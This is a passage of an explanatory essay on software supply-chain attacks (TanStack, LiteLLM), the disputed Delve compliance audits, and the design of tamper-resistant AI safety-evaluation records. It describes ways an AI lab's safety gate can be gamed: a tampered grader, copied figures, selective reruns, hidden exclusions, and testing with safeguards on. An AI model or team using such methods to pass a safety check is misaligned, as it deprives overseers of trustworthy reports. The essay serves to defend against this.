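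A project should not publish anything from a failed run. Both runs of the release workflow failed, so an alert on packages published from failed runs would have fired. SLSA estimates that such an alert would have exposed the attack within minutes, and notes that the standard tools for verifying provenance do not check whether the run succeeded.

The alert has to wait until the run ends, though, because a check at the moment of publication would have found the run still in progress. By TanStack's timeline, the first batch reached npm eight seconds before its run ended, and the second six seconds before. A user's own gate could avoid this problem by waiting for the run to finish and then checking that it succeeded.

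The alert would also have depended on luck. TanStack says that the runs failed because the malware happened to break the project's tests, and that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. If the tests had passed, the alert would have had no failed run to detect. The alert takes little effort and is worth having, but the next attacker can avoid it by testing the malware first.

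TanStack suggests another check, for packages published from an unexpected workflow step. This would have caught the attack even if the tests had passed, because the malware published its packages during the testing and cleanup steps. But an attacker who controls files inside the build could instead alter the package and let the normal step publish it.

Another option is to require a person to approve each release. npm now offers optional staged publishing, in which a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* says that this applies even to trusted publishing, so a stolen workflow token would no longer be enough to release a package. The safeguard still depends on the maintainer noticing something wrong. TanStack's maintainers had just merged two fixes, so new versions in the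 queue might have looked normal. Since September 2026, a maintainer can approve a staged version only after a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), which gives the maintainer better evidence than a list of version numbers.

Users can also protect themselves by waiting before they install new versions. In the stolen-credential attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and refusing anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41. The TanStack attack is not among them, but the public warning came within half an hour, so the same delay would have given users ample time to hear of it. In July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, began waiting three days by default before proposing ordinary updates, though it still proposes security fixes at once.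 Waiting works for npm packages because researchers examine new versions as they appear. An AI lab can't rely on this for an unreleased model, because outsiders don't have access to it.

The most direct remedy is to remove the path the attackers took. GitHub partly did this for all its users in June 2026. Less trusted workflows can no longer alter the cache that other workflows share, and GitHub's standard tool for fetching code now refuses by default to fetch a stranger's code in the situations attackers most often exploit. TanStack removed the risky trigger from its workflows and turned off its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. SLSA also recommends independent rebuilding, in which someone else builds the package from the same source on separate machines. A clean rebuild would not have matched the infected packages.

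The lab could protect its safety evaluation in the same way by running it on machines that share no cache with everyday jobs and having a separate service sign the record, so that the evaluation scripts never hold the signing identity. Moving the signature alone would not be enough, because an attacker could change the grader to mark every answer as a refusal and still get a properly signed record of zero compliant answers. The lab has to protect the grader and the test requests as carefully as the signing identity.

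### The accusations against Delve

Companies that buy software often ask the seller for proof of good security before signing a contract, commonly a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines the seller's security controls, such as its rules on who can access customer data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organization manages information security.

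Delve sells software that helps companies get through these audits quickly. In March 2026, an anonymous writer or group calling itself DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), which accused the company of faking compliance for hundreds of customers. As quoted in The American Bazaar, DeepDelver alleged that Delve gave customers "fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened", wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and used audit firms that approved reports without real scrutiny.

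The claim about conclusions is the most serious for anyone who relies on such reports. A company can describe its own controls, and the auditor adds an independent judgment of whether that description is true. If the business paid to get the customer through the audit also writes that judgment, the auditor's signature may be genuine without adding any independent check.

The accuser based much of the case on a leaked spreadsheet of customers' draft reports. Two minor websites repeat the resulting figures slightly differently. ComplianceHub.Wiki writes that 493 or 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially identical, while WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* gives the figure as 493 of 494, with the same typo in each. Even if the count is right, audit firms reuse standard wording, so the typo could come from a shared template, and these were drafts rather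 than signed reports. Identical test results at hundreds of different companies would be much harder to explain.

Delve has denied the allegations. Its founder also offered every customer free retesting and a new audit, according to Digital Today. The offer is not an admission, since an innocent company might do the same to keep its customers. In April 2026, TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* still presented the matter as a whistleblower's accusation that Delve denied.

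The legal position is less clear. WeMoral mentions a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people, but it is a weak source for such a claim. Even if there is a lawsuit, its claims would remain allegations until a court ruled on them, and no court or regulator appears to have made a finding against Delve.

### LiteLLM and the limits of a certificate

The accusations drew much wider attention because, soon after DeepDelver's post, attackers planted malware in the software of one of Delve's customers, LiteLLM. The malware stole users' credentials. LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets other software use AI models from many companies through a single connection. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that LiteLLM's website was still advertising its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, and that the company had used Delve to get them. The malware was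 crude, and a bug in it crashed the computer of the person who discovered it, so the attack probably lasted only hours.

Nothing in the public record establishes that the fake certificates led to the attack. Neither certificate guarantees that a company is secure. A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on a defined set of controls, and a company with an honest report can still suffer a break-in. Santos-Grueiro lists the LiteLLM attack among those made with stolen credentials. A thorough auditor might have asked how the company protected the credentials for publishing its software, and the company might then have protected them better. But the audit might have covered only the company's hosted service and not the open-source release process.

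TechCrunch later confirmed that Delve had also handled the certifications of Context AI, a startup whose security incident led to a data breach at Vercel, a large web-hosting company. By the accuser's own account, Delve had hundreds of customers, and some of them would have had security incidents whoever had certified them, so two incidents alone don't show that Delve's customers were less secure. Showing that would require comparing their rate of incidents with that of similar companies.

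LiteLLM dropped Delve within days. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek both certifications again through Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and would look for independent auditors to verify the results. Digital Today reports that LiteLLM intends to choose the auditor itself. This would prevent the platform that prepares the evidence from also choosing the auditor, but LiteLLM would still be choosing who audits it.

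LiteLLM also adopted signed attestations for its releases after the attack, according to Santos-Grueiro, who found none on earlier releases. This addresses the attack more directly than a new certificate does, because users can now tell if a release bypassed the project's usual workflow.

Customers who relied on Delve's work have a problem even if they knew of no fault in it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally liable. A company that has shown a SOC 2 report to its own customers can't easily tell them now that it never checked how the report was produced.

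### An accurate record and an allegedly false one

In both cases, a gate that read the records carefully would have found nothing wrong. TanStack's provenance had a valid signature, matched the packages by digest and contained the expected values. If the accusations against Delve are true, its customers' reports would also have passed, because a real audit firm had signed them, they named the right company, and they gave a favorable conclusion.

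But the two would have failed for different reasons. TanStack's record was accurate, but the process behind it was compromised. The build ran on the stated system, from the stated branch, and also used a poisoned file from the cache. The provenance did not show this, and SLSA's specification requires only a best effort at listing a build's inputs. In the Delve case, the record itself allegedly described meetings and tests that had never taken place. An execution check would have caught any invented tests, but a basic one would have passed TanStack's build.

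A remedy for one therefore does little against the other. A level 3 build platform would sign invented board minutes as securely as real ones. An honest auditor who interviewed TanStack's maintainers and inspected their written procedures could easily have missed the cache. The maintainers themselves had missed it, even though a researcher had documented that kind of attack in 2024.

The lab's safety evaluation could fail in either way. An intruder might alter the grader, so that the team runs the evaluation in good faith and signs a wrong result. Or a team under pressure might copy last month's figures into the form and never run the evaluation. The lab needs better-protected machines to guard against tampering by an intruder. These wouldn't stop the team from submitting old figures, because the team controls the machines and can make them sign almost anything, so the lab also needs someone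 with no stake in the release to look at the model's actual answers.

The people involved also had different reasons to want an accurate record. TanStack's maintainers were victims of the attack, and they published a frank account that criticized their own lack of alerts and failure to review risky workflows. In the arrangement DeepDelver describes, nobody who handled the report had much reason to slow it down. The customer wanted a certificate quickly, Delve sold speed, and the audit firms got a steady supply of work. The customer's own customers were the ones who stood to lose, and they saw only the finished report.

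### Why organizations produce documents for the checker

Sociologists described this kind of drift long before automated release gates existed. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) tried to explain why so many organizations have formal structures that bear little relation to their daily work. They argued that organizations depend on outsiders for money and approval, and that outsiders expect to see certain things, such as a safety department or a planning process. An organization that adopts these looks responsible. If following them strictly would interfere with the work, the organization keeps the structure for show and does the work another way, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They added that such organizations avoid close inspection because it would reveal the gap, and that people inside and outside rely on an assumption of good faith.

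In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power applied a similar idea to auditing. In Britain, audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of public life. Auditors could rarely judge a surgeon's or a teacher's work directly, so they examined the organization's own system for controlling that work. Organizations responded by building systems that were easy to audit. Power warned that the paperwork could become decoupled from the work, as Meyer and Rowan described, or that audits could reshape the work into whatever an auditor can check.

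Both can happen at an AI lab. The rule that looks only for a file named safety_eval is an example of decoupling. The takeover is harder to notice. Suppose the safety team used to spend three weeks trying to break each new model any way it could. The gate requires a count, so the team switches to a fixed list of 1,000 requests. The team still does real testing, the record is accurate and the gate runs smoothly, but the team may have given up the better test because its results could not be recorded as a count.

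The theory could also explain why customers might not have questioned a suspiciously fast audit. Many of them needed a SOC 2 report to satisfy a buyer's checklist, which probably required only that the report exist. Oliver, a commentator, argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that businesses have turned SOC 2 into a checkbox exercise and that a scandal was bound to follow, though he says he has not verified the allegations.

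The evidence for the wider account is mixed. Meyer and Rowan's paper is mainly theoretical, and Power built his case mostly by interpreting British institutions, without measuring how often audits become rituals. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat more firmly supports one part of the account. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory usually chose and paid its own auditor. Under this system, auditors routinely satisfied the regulator by reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

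But the same experiment suggests that audits don't have to become empty. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so which mattered most is hard to tell, and measuring smoke from a chimney is simpler than judging a company's security. Still, the false reports resulted largely from who chose and paid the auditors and whether anyone checked their work, all of which can be changed.

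Neither 2026 case is good evidence for the theory. TanStack hardly fits it, because its provenance was part of the real release process and the trouble came from an attack. Delve's case would fit better, but it is unproven, and it drew attention because it was extreme. If evidence was invented, fraud for profit is also a simpler explanation than a slow drift into ritual.

Meyer and Rowan expected less ceremony where outsiders can easily measure what an organization produces. Programmers who use a JavaScript library find out quickly if it stops working, so a maintainer gains little from a false test report. Customers of an AI lab can't tell so easily whether a model is safe, since the worst failures may be rare or may appear only when a determined attacker provokes them. If Meyer and Rowan are right, safety evaluations should produce more empty paperwork than ordinary software tests do. Nobody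 seems to have measured this, but a lab could start by giving someone outside the safety team a few randomly chosen evaluation records each month and having that person ask to see the answers behind them.

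## What an evaluation record must contain

The `safety-eval` format from earlier contains only two counts and a time, so a colleague can't use it to find the model's answers behind a safety record. Suppose the safety team has since cut its test from 1,000 harmful requests to 500 to save time, and the new model complies with 12 of them. That is 2.4%, under the 3% limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that such a rate depends on the model and also on how the testers tried to get harmful answers, how they chose the requests and what they counted as harm. Changing any of these testing choices can change the rate even if the model stays the same, so the record has to cover them too.

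### Fields and the mistakes they prevent

| Field | Mistake that someone could make without it |
|---|---|
| Digests of the weights and tokenizer, and the serving setup | Crediting this model with another model's result, or with the result of a faulty copy |
| Digest of the test set | Thinking the model improved when someone swapped in easier requests |
| Digest of the test code | Mistaking a change in the software for a change in the model |
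| System prompt, sampling settings and tools | Relying on refusals that came from a cautious instruction customers won't have |
| Safeguards active during the test | Crediting the model for answers that a separate filter blocked |
| Every request, answer and score | Missing one category in which the model often complies |
| The grader, its instructions and its error rates | Counting compliance that the grader missed as refusal |
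| Exclusions, with reasons | Dropping bad answers as "errors" |
| Effort spent on getting the model to comply | Concluding that the model won't comply when nobody tried hard |
| All earlier runs | Taking one lucky run for normal behavior |

The test software can change a model's score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same set of exam questions, from evaluators who used different test software.

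The weights' digest doesn't establish how the model behaved during the evaluation, either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the EU, warns that quantization or a bug in the serving software can degrade a model in ways that averages don't reveal. In a test of refusals, a broken copy can look safe because its answers are gibberish and so contain no usable instructions for making a poison.

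*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) calls it ideal to test a model both with and without safeguards. The test without safeguards simulates an attacker who has bypassed them, and the other shows how the protected product behaves. A lab that publishes only the result with safeguards can make its model look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak.

The individual answers let a reader see whether failures are concentrated in one kind of request. If all 12 failures came from the 40 requests about poisons, the model complied with 30% of those requests, and the overall rate of 2.4% describes it poorly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that without such data, nobody can assess whether a test is valid. The paper introduces an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items to show that sharing the data is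 practical. The archive can also help researchers find faulty questions.

Excluding requests from the results can unintentionally hide a failure. Suppose the servers timed out on 20 of the 500 requests, and the team left those out and reported that the model complied with 12 of the remaining 480, or 2.5%. If the model was complying with all 20 when the time ran out, the true figure is 32 in 500, or 6.4%. This is quite possible, since a page of instructions takes longer to write than a refusal. A cautious gate would count every missing answer as compliance until someone reruns the request.

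Effort is the hardest field to fill in well. The record should list the methods the team tried, the hours it spent and the settings it discarded. A gate can require a minimum number of hours, but that doesn't ensure the attempts were skilled. The International Network also wants evaluators to adjust their prompts on one part of the data and report results on another, and it calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its guidance is mainly for tests of ability and excludes refusal tests, but the same reasoning applies to them. If the lab trains its model to refuse the 500 final requests, the model will pass on those and may fail on others.

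### The grader's mistakes

Labs often use a second language model as the grader, and it makes two kinds of error. It can miss a compliant answer, or it can raise a false alarm by marking a refusal as compliance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the reported rate for both. In the lab's terms, the standard correction is:

```
true rate ≈ (marked rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)
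```

If the grader misses 30% of compliant answers and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 3.4%, not the lab's 2.4%, and the model should fail. If the grader misses nothing but wrongly marks 1% of refusals as compliant, the true rate is only about 1.4%. Nearly all the answers are refusals, so that 1% accounts for about five of the 12 marks.

An overall agreement figure can't replace the two error rates. Suppose the model complied with 12 of the 500 requests. A grader that marked every answer as a refusal would miss all 12 but still agree with a careful human 97.6% of the time. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and would be zero for that grader, but kappa can't be used in the formula above.

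To estimate how many compliant answers the grader missed, people have to reread answers it marked as refusals. If they reread 100 of the 488 and find one compliant answer, the best guess is that there are about five in all 488, which would bring the total to 17 in 500, or 3.4%. One error in 100 is weak evidence, but it should at least stop an automatic release until someone rereads the other 388.

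The team also can't assume that last year's error rates still apply. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a grader's error rates can depend on what it reads, so in general they do not carry over from one AI agent to another. The paper does not include a trial on real agent evaluations with live graders, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown. The team can estimate the grader's error rates for each new model by rereading a sample of that model's answers.

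### What existing formats record

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), comes closest to recording a whole run. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, its log has fields for the settings, the versions of the software packages, and every request, answer, score and error. The log identifies the saved version of the test code and flags any unsaved changes, which could make the code that ran differ from that version. It also records any use of a fallback model during the test. But it identifies the model under test only by name and settings, and has no digest of the model's weights or of the test set.

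People can also edit these logs. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains how to correct a score after a run, for example when the grader had a bug. The correction function keeps the old score and records the editor's name and reason. However, anyone with access to the file can also load the log, change it and write it back without using that function, so the lab should record the log's digest as soon as the run ends. The gate also needs its check for missing requests, because evaluators can set Inspect to carry on after individual requests fail.

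Akka, a software company, makes a tool that signs a bundle in the in-toto format after every red-team run, in which testers or software attack a model to provoke bad behavior. Akka's *Signed evidence* lists the bundle's contents, which are mostly the names and versions of the model, build, test set, attack styles and graders, along with a digest of the final report. Akka says the bundle also contains the outcome of every attempt, but the list has no field for this. It also has no fields for a digest of the weights, the sampling settings, the graders' error rates or earlier runs. The key that signs the bundle also signs the developer's releases, so the signature shows only that the developer vouches for its own test.

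STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, is a checklist of 28 criteria for published reports on chemical and biological tests. It covers much that software logs omit, such as which safeguards were active, how much effort went into bypassing them, and whether the lab set its criteria before the test. But it requires only one sample question and answer per test, and no digests. It also grades only the reporting, so, as McCaslin and colleagues state, a badly flawed evaluation can earn full marks if the report describes it fully. A high STREAM score would therefore be a poor condition for release.

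*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds details of who ran the evaluation, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The accusations against Delve raise these same questions. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to early 2025. Only seven gave any information about the evaluators' access and resources, and only three covered how the evaluators were selected or paid. Reporting may have improved since then.

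| | Inspect log | STREAM | Audit Cards | Akka bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name | Version | General description | Name and build |
| Test set | Name and item numbers | Size and origin | General description | Name and version |
| Settings and tools | Yes | Yes | In outline | Attack styles only |
| Safeguards | No set field | Yes | Yes | No |
| All answers and scores | Yes | One example | No | Unclear |
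| Grader's accuracy | No | Agreement with people | No | No |
| Exclusions | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Effort | No | Yes | Time and resources | No |
| Earlier runs | A separate log for each | Number behind each figure | No | No |
| Who chose and paid the evaluators | No | No | Yes | No |
| Signature | No | No | No | Yes |

No format in the table would be enough for the lab's gate, but the lab can combine them. It could store the full Inspect log and sign a short record that points to it:

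```
model:       digest of weights and tokenizer; serving software
test:        digest of the 500 requests; digest of the test code
conditions:  digest of system prompt; temperature 1.0; no tools; filters off
counts:      planned 500; complied 12; refused 488; missing 0
grader:      digest of its weights and instructions
             people reread 100 refusals and 12 compliances: 0 errors
effort:      60 hours; list of methods tried
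evaluators:  names; who chose and paid them
plan:        digest of the plan registered before the run
runs:        run 1 of 1 planned; address of the list of all runs
log:         digest and address of the full log
```

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends creating the evaluation record when the run starts, adding the digests when it ends, and having the CI system check the record against a fixed format. That check has to be strict. The format that Batzner and colleagues designed for a public archive of results deliberately allows incomplete records, so that the archive can include old scores from papers and leaderboards. If the lab reused the archive's check in its gate, a record could pass without any sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words.

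### Twelve failures in 500 requests

Even with a complete record and a perfect grader, the lab doesn't know that the model's true rate is below 3%. The 500 requests are a sample of the harmful requests people might make, and another 500 would give a different count. A model with a true rate of 4% would score under 3% in about one test in ten.

A confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one. The method behind a 95% interval captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For counts like these, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one over the usual error bars, which are too narrow on small tests and have zero width if the model never fails. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also finds the usual method unreliable and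 the Wilson interval much more accurate.

The upper end of the Wilson interval is:

```
upper = ( p + z²/2n + z × √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 failures in 500 requests, the upper end of the interval is (0.0240 + 0.0038 + 0.0140) / 1.0077, or about 4.1%, and the lower end is about 1.4%. The model's true failure rate could therefore be well below the limit or well above it.

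More requests narrow the interval. Some algebra turns the formula into a rule for how many the lab needs. The upper end falls below a limit L when

```
n > z² × L(1−L) / (L−p)²
```

With a limit of 3% and an observed rate of 2.4%, the lab needs about 3,100 requests. The number rises steeply as the observed rate approaches the limit. At 1%, 280 requests are enough, but at 2.8% the lab would need about 28,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes the same steep growth in tests of programs that learn to act by trial and error.

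The gate's author can apply this without putting the formula in the rule. For the lab's original test of 1,000 requests, the line `r.complied < 30` would become `r.complied < 20`. For the new test of 500, a model could comply with at most 7 requests and still pass, so one that complied with 12 would fail.

The gate's pass rule determines who bears the consequences of uncertainty about a model's safety. If the gate uses only the observed rate, a model exactly at the limit passes nearly half the time, and the public is exposed to the mistakes. Using the upper end of the uncertainty range shifts the burden to the lab, which faces delays and extra testing. The lab may object that this is unfair, because its model might well be safe enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) concedes a similar point about its own, more conservative bound, which could force developers to retrain or abandon models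 that are sufficiently safe.

The lab should usually bear the burden of sampling uncertainty, because it chooses the size of the test and outsiders can't add requests to a test they never see. If the upper end of the confidence interval must be below 3%, a model with a true rate of 2.4% would pass a test of 3,100 requests only about half the time, since its observed rate would often be a little higher. The lab would need about 6,000 requests for an 80% chance of passing. A less strict bound is reasonable when the lab can withdraw the model quickly, but much less so when it publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them. The lab's policy should state whether "fewer than 3%" refers to the observed rate or the upper end of the interval.

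The formula also assumes that the requests are independent. If the 500 are really 50 requests in ten wordings each, the model will tend to refuse or answer all ten wordings of a request together, and the test gives the lab little more information than 50 requests would. Bowyer and colleagues show that ignoring this grouping makes the interval too narrow. The record should therefore include which requests belong together.

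For harms much rarer than 3%, a larger test may not help enough. Kaur considers a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test. This result is 77% as likely if the model causes harm once in 1,000 requests as it is if the model causes harm once in 2,000, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about which rate is correct. For still rarer harms, even 100,000 prompts are too few. Kaur still sees value in such tests, because the same result is strong evidence for the lower figure when the question is whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%.

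### Five chances to pass

A confidence bound is valid only if the lab reports the result whatever it is. If the team can rerun the test and submit the best result, the bound's stated confidence level is no longer reliable.

Under the simpler rule, a model passes if its observed rate is under 3%. A model with a true rate of about 3.6% has roughly a 20% chance of passing on 500 requests. Over five separate runs, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five, and so a 67% chance of passing at least one. A gate that receives only the passing record will release a model that would probably fail any single test.

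This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, as they would be if each used fresh requests. If every run used the same 500 requests, the results would vary less, because a request that succeeds once will often succeed again. They would still vary somewhat. The International Network notes that a model's answers can differ between runs even at temperature zero, partly because of how servers group requests. The team can also add variation by changing the system prompt or the grader between runs.

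The stricter rule helps because the same model would comply with 7 or fewer of 500 requests in well under 1% of runs. But a script can start hundreds of runs, so the lab still needs a way to prevent people from choosing which run to report.

The remedy is to register a plan before the first run, in addition to keeping the list of every run that the lab already needs. The plan should specify the settings, the grader, the number of runs, the allowed reasons for excluding an answer, how the team will combine the results, and the digests of the model, test set and test code. In the earlier example, only the last of the five runs was under the limit. If the plan had been to pool all five, the model would have failed, with 168 compliant answers in 5,000, or 3.4%.

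Teams also have honest reasons to start extra runs, such as finding bugs. The International Network advises labeling each run as debugging, development or final. The label is useful only if the team has to choose it at the start, because otherwise the team can relabel a failed final run as debugging. A team should be allowed to restart a final run after a crash, but the crashed attempt should stay on the list with any answers it produced.

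Adding requests until the upper end drops below 3% is also a kind of selection. The lab can avoid it by fixing the size of the test in advance. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* instead suggests a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough to stay valid however often someone checks the results.

The list of runs should also cover closely related models. A team could save five slightly different versions near the end of training, test each one once and release the version that passed. Each version would have a different digest, so its record would show only one run. A gate could catch this by looking up every recent run on the same test set instead of only those with the same model digest.

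*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from repeating an experiment until they like the result. The paper is responding to an objection, which it quotes, that registration adds little when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Its argument is convincing for a release test, where the team knows in advance which result it wants. Registration still allows exploratory runs, as long as the team labels them as such.

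It is harder to stop a team from rehearsing in private and registering a run only when it expects to pass. *MemStrata* (2026) acknowledges that digests and signatures can't prevent someone from choosing favorable results outside the official test software. The lab can make this more difficult by giving the final requests to someone outside the team, who releases them only for a registered run. The team could still practice on similar requests, as it should.

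### Records that the lab can't publish

A full record contains material that the lab has good reason to keep private. It includes 500 harmful requests and, worse, 12 answers that might work as instructions. Publishing the requests would also spoil the test, because developers could train later models, even by accident, to refuse those particular requests. The system prompt, the filters and the ways around them would interest competitors and attackers.

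These are strong reasons not to publish the log, but they don't justify withholding most of the short record. The number of requests, the counts, the missing answers, the grader's error rates and the number of runs reveal nothing about poisons.

For the rest, the lab can commit to the log without showing it by publishing the log's digest when the run ends. An auditor who later gets access can then confirm that the log is unchanged. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems that score grant applications, using a signed packet that includes digests of the model's complete input and output.

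With a single digest of the whole record, the lab must show an auditor everything or nothing. If it computes a digest for each request and its answer, and then a digest of the list of digests, it can show just the items the auditor picks. It should add a random string to each item before computing the digests, since otherwise anyone could guess a short entry such as "refused" and check the guess against its digest. The auditor should pick items at random after the lab has published the final digest. If ten compliant answers are hidden among the 488 marked as refusals, a check of 100 will find at least one about 90% of the time. Digests do not show that the answers came from the model, which takes other methods.

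Commitments can also keep a test secret from the lab. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a planned mode that lets the test software check the expected answers without letting the developers read them. For now, ECP reports are unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit.

A simpler way to protect a test is to let an outside body hold it. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST, the US standards institute, has begun testing models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. Developers can't train on questions they haven't seen, but they also can't notice a faulty question or dispute a score, so the outside body needs its own reviewers and should release old questions once it stops using them.

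Finally, the lab can show the sensitive parts to an independent reviewer. STREAM lets a lab leave hazardous details out of its public report if a third party, such as a government AI institute, has seen them and the report includes that party's statement. A gate can require the reviewer's signature, but it can't check how careful the review was. The statement should include the log's digest and specify what the reviewer read, because "we reviewed the evaluation" could mean reading all 500 answers or watching a ten-minute presentation.

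## Repeating an evaluation to confirm its result

A reviewer who reads all 500 answers still can't tell whether the model wrote them. A script could have produced the whole log, or someone could have replaced eight compliant answers with refusals before computing the log's digest. The most direct execution check is to send the model the same requests again and compare the results. Software engineers use a strict version of this check that works well, but it is harder with language models because the same model often answers the same request differently.

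### Rebuilding software from source

Heise's *Debian 14* explains that a software package is reproducible if anyone who builds it from the same source code in the same build environment gets a bit-identical file. An independent party can then rebuild the package and compare digests, which would have exposed the malware in TanStack's packages. If the digests match, nobody has inserted anything between the source and the package, unless the same tampering affected both machines.

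Debian, a free operating system, turned this comparison into a release gate in May 2026. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that Debian's software would block new packages from entering "testing", the collection that becomes the next stable version, if an independent rebuild could not reproduce them. The gate also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, the rebuilding service works from files created during the original build, and more than 98% of packages matched at the time. In a follow-up message, *Re* (2026), Gevers asked maintainers who need an exception to file a bug report, which leaves a record of each exception.

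Debian checks whether two files match exactly, so it never has to decide how much difference to allow. But a match shows only that the package came from its source, and a package built from harmful source code can match too.

### Why the same model answers differently

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the server turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. At temperature 0, the server always takes the top-scoring token, so people expect the same answer every time.

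Repeating an evaluation often doesn't reproduce the same output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

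Repeated runs can give different results because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest order of additions depends on the batch size, so other users' requests change the rounding in each answer. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one multiplication 1,000 times and got identical results, which is evidence against many engineers' earlier explanation that the differences arose because the parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order.

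These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied, but once the model picks a different token, everything after it can differ. Most such changes would not affect the lab's count, since two differently worded refusals get the same mark. But if the model is almost evenly split between opening with "Sure" and opening with "Sorry", a tiny difference could decide whether it complies or refuses, and so change the count.

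The hardware also affects the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of batch size and the type and number of GPUs, the processors that run most language models. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, according to Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. Cooper and colleagues also found that the date had caused what looked like a hardware problem. One Llama model's standard template puts the current date in the system prompt, so tests that ran past midnight sent the model different text. The researchers now use a fixed date.

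Changes in grading can affect the result more than any of this. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) regraded saved outputs without running any model again. In the case with the largest difference, the same agent results gave a pass rate of 34.2% or 13.3%, depending on the definition of a pass. If the lab's grader is a model that another company hosts and updates, the grades can also change even if nobody at the lab changes the grading rules.

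Results vary most for agents, because each action changes what the agent sees next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 tasks ten times in each of 12 configurations. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation. Scores also depend on the machines that agents work on. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic kept the model and tasks the same and changed only the limits on computing resources such as memory. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, partly because agents with more memory could install larger tools.

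### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

That slowdown is a serious problem for a company serving millions of customers. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. Newer methods lose less speed. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15% to 324% higher throughput from controlling the shape of each batch than from rewriting the calculations. The slowdown matters much less for a safety evaluation, since the lab can run 500 requests on separate machines and wait a little longer. The lab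 should also check that its ordinary servers give a similar count, because customers will use those.

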